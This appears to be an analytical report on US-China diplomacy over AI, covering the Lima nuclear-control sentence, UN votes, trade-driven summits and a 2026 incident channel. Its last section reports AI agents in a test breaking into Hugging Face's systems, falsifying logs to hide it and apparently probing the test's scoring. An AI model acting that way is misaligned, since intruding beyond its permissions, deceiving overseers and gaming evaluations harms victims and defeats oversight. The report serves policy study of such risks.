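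The Chinese original, as Han and Yang reported it for Xinhua, is slightly different. It reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means roughly that humans "should" keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could also be read as a promise to stand by an existing decision that humans control nuclear use. The official English translation supports the first reading, and the difference hardly matters in a readout, but treaty drafters working on two equally authentic texts would have to remove the ambiguity.

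The sentence does not mention AI, but both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added the words "instead of AI". Read literally, the commitment would also rule out an automatic launch system that ran on pre-programmed rules.

Beyond the sentence on nuclear weapons, the American account says the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety, and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account instead mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good". China had also left risk and safety out of its Woodside readout, so in Lima it made an exception only for the most extreme case, nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted the American text's sentences on nuclear weapons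 and military AI together, and a reader could easily have supposed that China had published both.

### Sullivan's explanation

Sullivan told reporters after the meeting that the sentence was the first statement of its kind by the United States and China, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He said they needed to start somewhere, and a simple principle was a good place to start.

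He classed the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He said he was not predicting further steps, because China would decide whether to take them. He had received no assurance that Trump's administration would carry the agreement forward.

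American officials had publicly sought a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons for months. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said Washington would welcome such a pledge from China and Russia. GZERO's later *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called the Lima agreement a "big victory" for Biden after months of reported resistance. A reporter in Lima noted that China had recently refused to endorse a document on the same subject from a conference in Seoul, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese, but replied that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

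### What the sentence covers and omits

Nuclear command, control and communications comprises all the systems a state uses to run its nuclear forces. RSIS lists their functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing the forces and carrying out commands. The Lima sentence covers one of these, the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out the early-warning system that reports an attack, the software that suggests targets, and whatever selects the data a leader sees.

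Armed forces have most reason to use AI in those areas, because the work involves sorting large amounts of data quickly, but AI could also fail badly there. RSIS points out that an AI system would have few real examples to learn from, so one that performs well in simulations may still raise false alarms in operation. An enemy could corrupt its training data, for example to make it ignore certain threats. Operators under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports similar warnings from experts, including former military officials, that false data could lead to a hasty launch.

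Neither government defined "human control". It could mean that a president examines the evidence with advisers and reaches an independent view, or that a president presses a button to approve what a machine proposes. The leaders also affirmed a need for human control without stating any commitment by either country. A treaty would normally name the parties and set out their obligations.

The sentence also provides no way to verify compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot detect which software an early-warning centre runs. Inspectors who examined the software would learn how the system works, and that knowledge would help an enemy deceive or disable it. An outsider would probably never see a breach, as with the two countries' 1998 pledge not to aim nuclear missiles at each other.

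### Six minutes to decide

Suppose a leader has six minutes before missiles from a nearby submarine could land. In the first minute, an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack with 99 percent confidence. It then ranks an immediate launch as the best response, because the country would lose most of its land-based missiles by waiting. Officers need three minutes to reach the leader on a secure line and explain the situation. The leader asks whether the report is right. The officers cannot reconstruct the system's reasoning in the time left, so they repeat the 99 percent figure, and the leader orders the launch.

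A human made that decision and could have refused, so the government kept to the Lima sentence. But the leader believed an attack was under way because of the machine's warning, and chose from a list the machine had ranked.

The figure of 99 percent may also mean much less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, which is about once in 27 years. Suppose too that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

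(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the alarm came during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day was one in a thousand, the chance that it was real would be about 91 percent. The leader therefore has to consider the alarm together with the political situation, about which a diplomat or an intelligence chief may provide more information than the warning system. Judging the situation takes time, and the leader in the example has about two minutes.

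In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite report of incoming American missiles was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. A government could replace everyone in Petrov's position with software and still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a person gave the final order.

The two countries may still have reason to use AI in early warning, because a system that recognised a false alarm before human analysts did could give the leader more time. A rule on early warning would have to separate uses that help a leader think from uses that rush the leader, which makes it much harder to write than a rule about who gives the order.

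### American policy is wider than the Lima sentence

Biden had set a broader rule for his own government three weeks before Lima. His national security memorandum on AI, published on 24 October 2024, came with a framework that lists prohibited uses. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), agencies may not use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies can seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements but not from its prohibitions.

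The word "informing" matters because, in the six-minute example, it would prevent the American warning system from sending its assessment to the president with no person in between. But an officer who passed on the assessment after a ten-second glance might still count as a human in the loop.

Congress addressed the same point in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A president cannot revoke a statute as easily as a memorandum. But a declaration of policy carries no penalty if the United States departs from it, and gives China no right to complain.

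The United States kept its position after the change of president. In October 2025, Trump's diplomats joined Britain and France in restating their commitment to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) records. This standard is wider than the one the United States agreed with China.

China has said much less in public about what AI is allowed to do in its nuclear command system. It has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that kept such a pledge would have less need for a machine that could launch quickly. But the policy does not specify how China would determine that it was under attack, and an AI system could mislead its leaders about that.

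### The suspended arms control talks

In July 2024 China suspended the arms control talks that had begun the previous November, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the sentence on human control. China was apparently willing to affirm a principle about nuclear weapons while refusing to hold arms control talks.

The Lima agreement did not revive arms control. A year later, on 3 November 2025, the American delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that China and Russia "have not engaged in meaningful arms control" and that China was building up its nuclear forces rapidly and opaquely. The remarks appear in an automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This is one side's complaint, and China has long replied that the United States and Russia have far more warheads and should reduce theirs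 first. Sullivan had hoped that Lima would be a foundation for joint work on nuclear risk, but American diplomats would probably not have spoken this way if that work had been going well.

### The summits on military AI

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, where governments have discussed military AI since 2023, alongside their debates at the UN. Both the United States and China endorsed the "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" and China did not. After a postponement, the third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither country endorsed its declaration.

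The wording of the Seoul blueprint helps to explain why China could refuse that text in September and accept the Lima statement in November. The blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons used the broad American formula, which calls for human involvement in actions critical to informing a decision as well as executing it. The Lima sentence covered only the decision itself. China may not have changed its position much, and may have waited for wording that did not affect its warning systems. It could also have objected to other parts of the blueprint, which covered military AI in general.

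### The votes at the United Nations in 2025

In October 2025 Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to address AI in nuclear command. The resulting resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar declarations. It goes well beyond Lima by demanding human control and oversight over whole command, control and communications systems, and by urging nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. The preamble expresses concern about "distortions in decision-making environments" and shortened response times, the two dangers in the six-minute example.

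The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico's delegate told the committee that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to another automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Neither government quoted in the resolution supported it.

The disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States among the eight votes against. Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but France explained its vote on 31 October. The full Assembly voted on this resolution and two others on military AI on 1 December. The totals and the American votes below come from the United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the UN General Assembly's library record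 confirms the total for the nuclear resolution.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Not among those against or abstaining |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |

RSIS lists China among the 44 states that abstained in the vote on nuclear command, though the press release does not name those states. The press release does name every state that opposed the resolution on AI in the military domain or abstained on it. China is not named as having opposed or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

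No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution on nuclear command. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar, and that Russia thought nuclear-armed states should discuss it among themselves first. Some countries without nuclear weapons shared part of the Western criticism. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to seek agreement and that the nuclear-armed states had still "elected to turn their back".

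The United States objected more fundamentally to the resolution on AI in the military domain. Klare notes that it had voted for a similar one in 2024. In its 2025 *Explanation of vote*, it told the committee that it would reject any UN effort "to assert control over AI". It also welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI outside the UN, which left room for an agreement with China. But China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI rules, so the two governments disagree about where to negotiate as well as what.

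The American government restated its wider commitment in the same speech that explained its vote against the nuclear resolution, so the vote should not be read as a retreat from Lima. Nuclear-armed states also tend to resist resolutions in which other countries tell them how to manage their weapons, and this one repeatedly called for the weapons' total elimination. The vote does show how far the two governments were prepared to go. The resolution asked them to publish their policies and work towards common definitions, and without both, no one could judge whether a country was keeping to the Lima sentence.

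### A first step, or a promise that cost nothing

Sullivan's own remarks support the view that the promise required no concession. If nobody was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons, neither president gave anything up by promising not to. Biden and Xi also had selfish reasons not to want software that could start a war without them. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on its command of the armed forces. When a government promises to do what it would have done anyway, its later compliance shows little about the effect of the promise.

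China took more than a year to accept the sentence, which is odd if accepting it required no concession. China may have feared that any statement about nuclear command would lead to questions about its nuclear forces, which it prefers to keep secret. Or it may have cared little about the content and withheld agreement because Washington wanted it, as it had done with military contacts after 2022. Only the first explanation would mean that China made a real concession on nuclear weapons. The public evidence does not show which is right.

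A promise that is easy to make can also matter more later. No general in 2024 wanted to automate the decision to launch, but faster missiles and faster enemy software could make that tempting in a decade. A government that then wanted to automate it would have to abandon a position its president had affirmed in public. But it could do so in secret, so the promise would restrain it only if its own officials objected or someone leaked the change.

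Sullivan saw the Lima statement as a first step, which implied that more could follow. In the next year, the two governments did not reopen arms control talks or hold a second round of talks on AI, and neither voted for the resolution that quoted their statement. When Bessent claimed a broader understanding on military AI in November 2026, he had no written text to support the claim.

The commitment in the Lima sentence would be the easiest binding rule for the two countries to agree on. A treaty requiring both to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands would restrict a use of AI, and neither would have to change its forces to comply. Their English wording already matched in November 2024. They still have not made the rule a legal obligation, so disagreement about the rule itself can't be the only obstacle to a treaty.

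## Trump and Xi in 2025: AI as a matter of trade

Trump and Xi spoke by phone four times in 2025 and met once, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. None of the published accounts of these conversations mentions the risks of AI, human control over nuclear weapons, or the government talks on AI that Xi and Biden had promised at Woodside. Xi mentioned AI once, as a possible area of cooperation, and Trump talked about the chips that companies use to develop it.

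### Four calls and a meeting

| Contact | Subjects in the American account | Subjects in the Chinese account | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, 17 January | Trade, fentanyl, TikTok | Trade, Taiwan, Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict | None |
| Call, 5 June | Trade, an exchange of visits | Trade, Taiwan, Chinese students | None |
| Call, 19 September | Trade, fentanyl, Ukraine, TikTok | Trade, TikTok, the Second World War | None |
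| Busan, 30 October | Tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl, farm goods, chips | Trade, China's economic plans, fields for cooperation | As cooperation (China); only through chips (US) |
| Call, 24 November | Ukraine, fentanyl, farm goods | The Busan agreements, Taiwan, Ukraine | None |

The American accounts of the calls are short and come mostly from Trump's posts on his social network, Truth Social. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Xi and Trump Speak Via Phone* reports that his list of topics for the January call ended with "many other subjects", and Michigan Public's *Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping hold a call* (2025) reports that his list for November ended with "etc." The two men could therefore have discussed AI without Trump recording it, but the much fuller Chinese readouts of the four calls do not mention AI either.

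Diplomats also had little chance of arranging a shared sentence like the one in Lima when the U.S. account was a few lines that Trump wrote and posted.

In January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "a channel of strategic communication" on major issues of shared interest, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President-Elect Donald J. Trump* (2025). AI could have been one of those issues, but the readout does not list the subjects the channel would cover.

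A trade war then dominated the relationship. Burke (2025) reports in *US-China trade talks to move forward after Trump-Xi call* that the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent and China raised its own to 125 percent, and that in May both cut them sharply for 90 days. Negotiators arranged the truce in Geneva, where the AI talks had taken place a year earlier. Trump said his June call with Xi lasted about an hour and a half and dealt almost entirely with trade.

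*President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (International Department of the CPC Central Committee, 2025), the Chinese account of the June call, records that Xi wanted more communication in foreign affairs, trade, military matters and law enforcement. He did not mention AI, although his government had agreed with Sullivan the previous August to hold a second round of AI talks.

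By September the most prominent technology on the agenda was TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Washington wanted under American control. Trump said his call with Xi had made progress on "the approval of the TikTok Deal" (Michigan Public, 2025). TikTok uses a form of AI to choose what its users see, but Xi treated the app as a business matter. In the Chinese readout of the call, he welcomed commercial negotiations that followed market rules and Chinese law (Zichen Wang, 2025, *Chinese readout of Xi-Trump phone call on Friday*).

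### What Busan settled

The Busan meeting produced a one-year truce, made up largely of suspensions. On 9 October China had announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and electronics. China agreed to suspend them for a year, according to The Star's *Rare earth curbs, chip probes paused* (2025). The United States also suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

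The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the other terms. The United States cut its fentanyl tariffs by ten percentage points and kept other tariff increases suspended until 10 November 2026. China promised to act against exports of the chemicals used to make the drug, to suspend its retaliatory tariffs, and to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. Kurtenbach (2025) noted that the first Chinese comments were less specific and suggested that the deal was unfinished.

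The White House document sets a tonnage and a timetable for soybeans but does not mention AI. Under its terms on computer chips, China would end its investigations of American chip companies and help the chipmaker Nexperia resume exports from its factories in China. Nexperia makes older types of chip for general industry, not the advanced processors used to train AI models.

The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), mentions AI in one sentence. Xi saw "good potential" for joint work on illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and said the responsible departments should strengthen their dialogue. A separate sentence lists the economy, trade, energy and "other fields" as areas where the two presidents agreed to cooperate more. AI was therefore Xi's suggestion,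 and nothing in the readout shows that Trump accepted it.

At Woodside both governments had written that they would hold talks on AI, so Xi's sentence on AI at Busan was a step backwards. It was still somewhat useful to anyone in Beijing who wanted to resume the talks, because officials could again cite Xi on AI. But he had asked for cooperation and did not mention danger, so a department could have met that request with an exchange of researchers.

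### The chips Trump did not discuss

The day before the meeting, Trump said he might talk to Xi about Blackwell, the latest generation of AI chips from the American company Nvidia, which he called "super duper". American export controls kept them out of China, and selling them there would have reversed the policy that Chinese delegates complained about in Geneva in 2024. After the meeting, Trump told reporters on his plane that Blackwell had not come up. Hawkins and Xiao (2025), in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China*, report that Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, did not think such sales were "on the table right now".

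Trump and Xi did discuss Nvidia's access to China in general. Trump said he had told Xi that this was a matter between China and the company, with the US government as "the arbitrator or the referee", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). The description was odd because Nvidia needed licences from Trump's own government to sell the chips. Xinhua's account of the meeting didn't mention chips but did mention cooperation on AI, which the US side left out.

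At Woodside, Xi had complained that export controls were holding back China's technological progress. He had less reason to press this in Busan, because China was by then turning away some of the chips it was allowed to buy. In April 2025, the Trump administration had banned exports of the H20, the most powerful Nvidia chip then permitted in China. It reversed the ban in July in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 sales there. Chinese regulators then asked Nvidia whether the chip contained a backdoor, and warned Chinese companies about buying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to almost nothing.

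China may have been building up its own chipmakers, holding out for better American chips, or both. People familiar with discussions in the Chinese market told reporters that Beijing expected domestic companies to catch up with the H20 soon. One of them said China would still consider a weakened Blackwell. Either way, offering an old chip would not have won many concessions from China in a negotiation on AI safety.

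Congress limited what Trump could offer. Hours after the meeting ended, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before buyers in countries under an arms embargo, including China. The Senate had already passed an earlier version. Many officials in Washington had feared that Trump would allow Blackwell chip sales to China in exchange for a wider trade deal, and Hawkins and Xiao describe the officials' relief when he did not.

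### The December decision

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the decision did not cover Blackwell or its planned successor, Rubin. The administration had debated the move for weeks, and Huang had met Trump in Washington a few days earlier, according to Bochen Han of the South China Morning Post.

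Trump wrote that he had informed Xi and that "President Xi responded positively!" The full post, reproduced in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025), requires that the sales be compatible with American national security and that the United States receive 25 percent. Trump did not mention asking China for anything related to the safety or military use of AI.

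Biden's officials had refused to negotiate over export controls. Trump showed that a president could loosen them, but he did it for revenue and to benefit an American company. If China wanted the H200, the United States made a concession that it could have exchanged for a commitment on AI. It kept some leverage by holding back the more valuable chips.

The decision was also easy to undo. Trump informed Xi of it but did not need his consent, and a later order from Washington could stop the sales again. If China accepted limits on its AI in return for chips, it would want a firmer promise, probably one written into the same agreement as the limits. US chip policy in 2025, with a ban in April, a reversal in July and a further loosening in December, gave China little reason to rely on anything less.

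### What the leaders told other audiences

Trump spoke of AI as dangerous in 2025, but there is no published record of him saying so to Xi. On 23 September, four days after their third call, he told the UN General Assembly that AI "could be one of the great things ever but it also can be dangerous" (CNN 2025, rush transcript). He was announcing an American-led effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

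The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and production of biological weapons since 1975. Both the United States and China belong to it, but it has no inspectors. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, so verifying compliance would require establishing what a laboratory intends to do as well as what it owns. AI might help by searching scientific papers, purchase records and satellite images for suspicious patterns. But even with better software, governments would have to hand over much of that data, and someone would have to visit the laboratories it flagged. Those political difficulties have held up verification for decades.

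Trump did not explain how the system would deal with any of this. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), from The Trench, a site about biological and chemical weapons, points out that the United States had opposed verification of the convention for more than two decades, so the speech seemed to announce a large change of policy. But it finds little substance in the less than two minutes Trump gave the subject. The Council on Foreign Relations also noted that he gave no details and passed up the chance to describe how the United States and China might work together.

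The proposal would have used AI to enforce an existing treaty without limiting AI itself. The administration opposed international limits on AI. The day after Trump's speech, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. American diplomats repeated the point that autumn when they voted against the UN resolution on military AI.

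Xi took the opposite position on international bodies. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November, two days after he met Trump in Busan and after Trump had left the country. Xi presented the organization as a way to set rules for AI and share its benefits.

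Governments normally create such an organisation by signing a convention, as China and others did with the International Organization for Mediation, so the proposal could produce a treaty on AI fairly quickly. But a charter that only set up an office and a schedule of meetings would not restrict anyone's AI, and the Trump administration was very unlikely to join a body whose purpose included global rules. The proposal therefore made a treaty that included China more likely, but did little to bring about one that bound both countries.

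Trump told the UN about the danger of AI, and Xi told his Asian neighbours about the need for rules, each in a forum where the other did not have to respond. Neither point appears in the accounts of their meeting in Busan.

### Why AI risk disappeared for a year

One explanation is that the Biden-era statements did not legally bind Trump, and his incoming team had shown little interest in resuming the AI talks. Trump had criticised much of Biden's foreign policy and had no political reason to keep a promise that Biden would get credit for.

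But Xi had made the same promises, and he was still in office. China's readouts from 2025 nonetheless contain no request for the second round of talks. China was willing to remind Washington of other commitments, as in June, when Xi told Trump that China was carrying out the Geneva trade agreement and that the United States should do the same. The change of president explains why the Americans dropped the subject, but it explains why the Chinese did only if they judged that asking was pointless or had never valued the talks much.

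The other explanation is that the two governments left the channel unused temporarily while they dealt with the more urgent trade dispute. With tariffs above 100 percent, neither had much time for AI safety, and a leader who offered to cooperate on it might have looked weak. The timing gives this some support, since AI returned to a Chinese readout at the meeting that settled the trade dispute, and the two governments announced a new dialogue on AI the following September.

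After the November call, with the truce in place, Trump wrote that the two countries could now "set our sights on the big picture", Fox News reported. Yet the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2025), is about Taiwan, Ukraine and the Busan agreements, and Trump's list of topics again included soybeans. A trade settlement may have been necessary for talks on AI risk, but it was not enough to start them. The Los Angeles Times later attributed the renewed talks to fears of an AI breakthrough.

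The 2026 meeting took place within economic talks, under different officials, and Global Times called it the "first dialogue on AI". This suggests that the process begun at Woodside had ended and the governments had started another, since officials resuming the old channel would probably have held a second round. The experience of 2024 may still have helped the people who planned the new talks, but the talks did not result from the leaders' original promise.

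The nuclear commitment outlasted the talks, and American diplomats restated their support for human control in the autumn of 2025. But the US had held that position since before the Lima statement, and Congress backed it, so it would probably have survived even if Biden and Xi had never met. The talks had no such domestic support. They depended on both presidents wanting them and lapsed when Biden left office.

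By mid-November 2025, two years after the Woodside promise, the United States and China had not begun to negotiate a rule, and the deadline suggested by the INF Treaty had passed. Forecasts of a treaty based on leaders' statements need to account for the American electoral calendar. Biden made the Woodside promise with 14 months left in his term and the Lima statement with nine weeks left, which was too little time to turn either into an agreement that would bind his successor.

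## Beijing and Washington, 2026: a new dialogue and an incident channel

AI returned to the leaders' agenda in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing on the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. On 19 May, after Trump had gone home, a reporter asked about AI at the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI and improving its governance. He gave no date or agenda and did not mention risks.

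The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit presented it as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. It also announced that the leaders would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Chinese officials later linked the AI talks to this goal. On 28 September Guo called them part of building such a relationship, Xinhua reported. The link protects the talks somewhat while relations are good, but disputes over other issues could disrupt them, as happened to the arms control talks in 2024.

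The May agreement was no stronger on paper than the one at Woodside, since the presidents had again promised only to hold talks. The main difference was that Trump had more than two and a half years left in office, more time than Biden had at Woodside and more than passed between the Geneva summit and the INF Treaty.

### The economic negotiators take over

Yang Tao, a diplomat, had led the Chinese delegation in 2024. In 2026 Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who were already negotiating over tariffs, took over the subject. China's foreign ministry said little about it. On 7 September an AFP reporter asked the ministry to confirm that AI talks would take place within weeks, and spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication, according to Phoenix Television. A month later, after the presidents had announced the dialogue, a Bloomberg reporter asked when it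 would first meet. Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, Wallstreetcn reported.

Bessent, He and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met in New York on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and adds in its last sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Four days later, the commerce ministry confirmed that this had been the first AI dialogue. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security.

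The incident channel was therefore an American idea. China accepted it within a week of the New York talks, whereas the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons had taken more than a year. China may have found the channel easier to accept because it did not involve Chinese nuclear forces and, as drafted, required very little. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, had also given both governments a practical reason to want one.

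One advantage of moving AI into economic talks is that Bessent and He meet often, have their presidents' confidence, and have things to trade. But because they also handle the economic dispute, it is harder to keep export controls, the sticking point in Geneva, out of the AI safety discussions. Loosening the chip controls was among Xi's main requests during his visit to Washington, according to Roytburg.

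The American specialists MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had advised in July, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the dialogue exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They proposed that the two countries exchange technical practices on shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They also wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because they thought the wrong mix of people had stalled the talks in Geneva. Bessent and He are senior officials, but neither is a technical expert.

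### The state visit of 23 to 25 September

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. That day Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that AI threatened global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

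Trump was not interested in rules, and wrote on Thursday morning that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi also proposed in their meeting that they continue the AI dialogue and guard together against misuse, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

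Xi's remark was the more cautious of the two, though it also helped China look responsible without giving up much. In July, China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Roytburg reads that as a criticism of American chip controls. A Chinese call for human control could therefore appeal to the governments China was recruiting.

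The White House published its fact sheet on the visit late on Friday, and the Chinese State Council published its text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
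| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two passages make the same points in the same order, so officials must have drafted them together. They match more closely than the passages from Woodside or Lima did, and this time the Chinese text uses the word "risks" next to AI.

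The small differences would matter more in a treaty. "In November" allows any of 30 days, while "by November" could mean any time up to the end of the month or, read strictly, before the month began. Both texts use the word "next" for the exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the New York talks as the first.

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. It said that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*), while the Chinese text continued to use "AI".

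The wording could also affect what the channel covers. Trump's officials apply "SI" to all AI, so they would presumably report an accident with an ordinary system. A later administration might read "SI incidents" as covering only systems far beyond human ability, which would exclude every incident so far.

The visit produced more specific commitments on trade than on AI. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two governments agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. On AI, they set a month for a meeting and left everything else open. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

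The September texts still come closer to a negotiating mandate than anything the leaders had said about AI before. They set a deadline for the next exchange, Bessent and He were already in charge, and the two governments had an incident channel to build. But the officials' task in the dialogue is to "exchange views", which they can do without negotiating, and the texts don't oblige either government to use the channel once it exists.

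### How a warning would travel

An AI accident that crosses a border can look like an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, Chinese investigators would find an intrusion from the United States and might assume the US government had ordered it. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. To send one, the US government would have to learn of the accident, decide it was serious enough to report, reach someone competent in Beijing, and tell that person enough to be useful.

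The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard each of these steps could be. Hugging Face is an American company that runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 of them got into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

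Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. It also matters when companies must report. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and contemporary press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

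If a law had required companies to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering that their system had caused it, OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Had the victim been Chinese, Beijing would have had those ten days to draw its own conclusions. A law that also required victims to report would have alerted the government to the break-in sooner, but the victim did not know whose agents were responsible. To shorten the delay, companies would have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an escape themselves.

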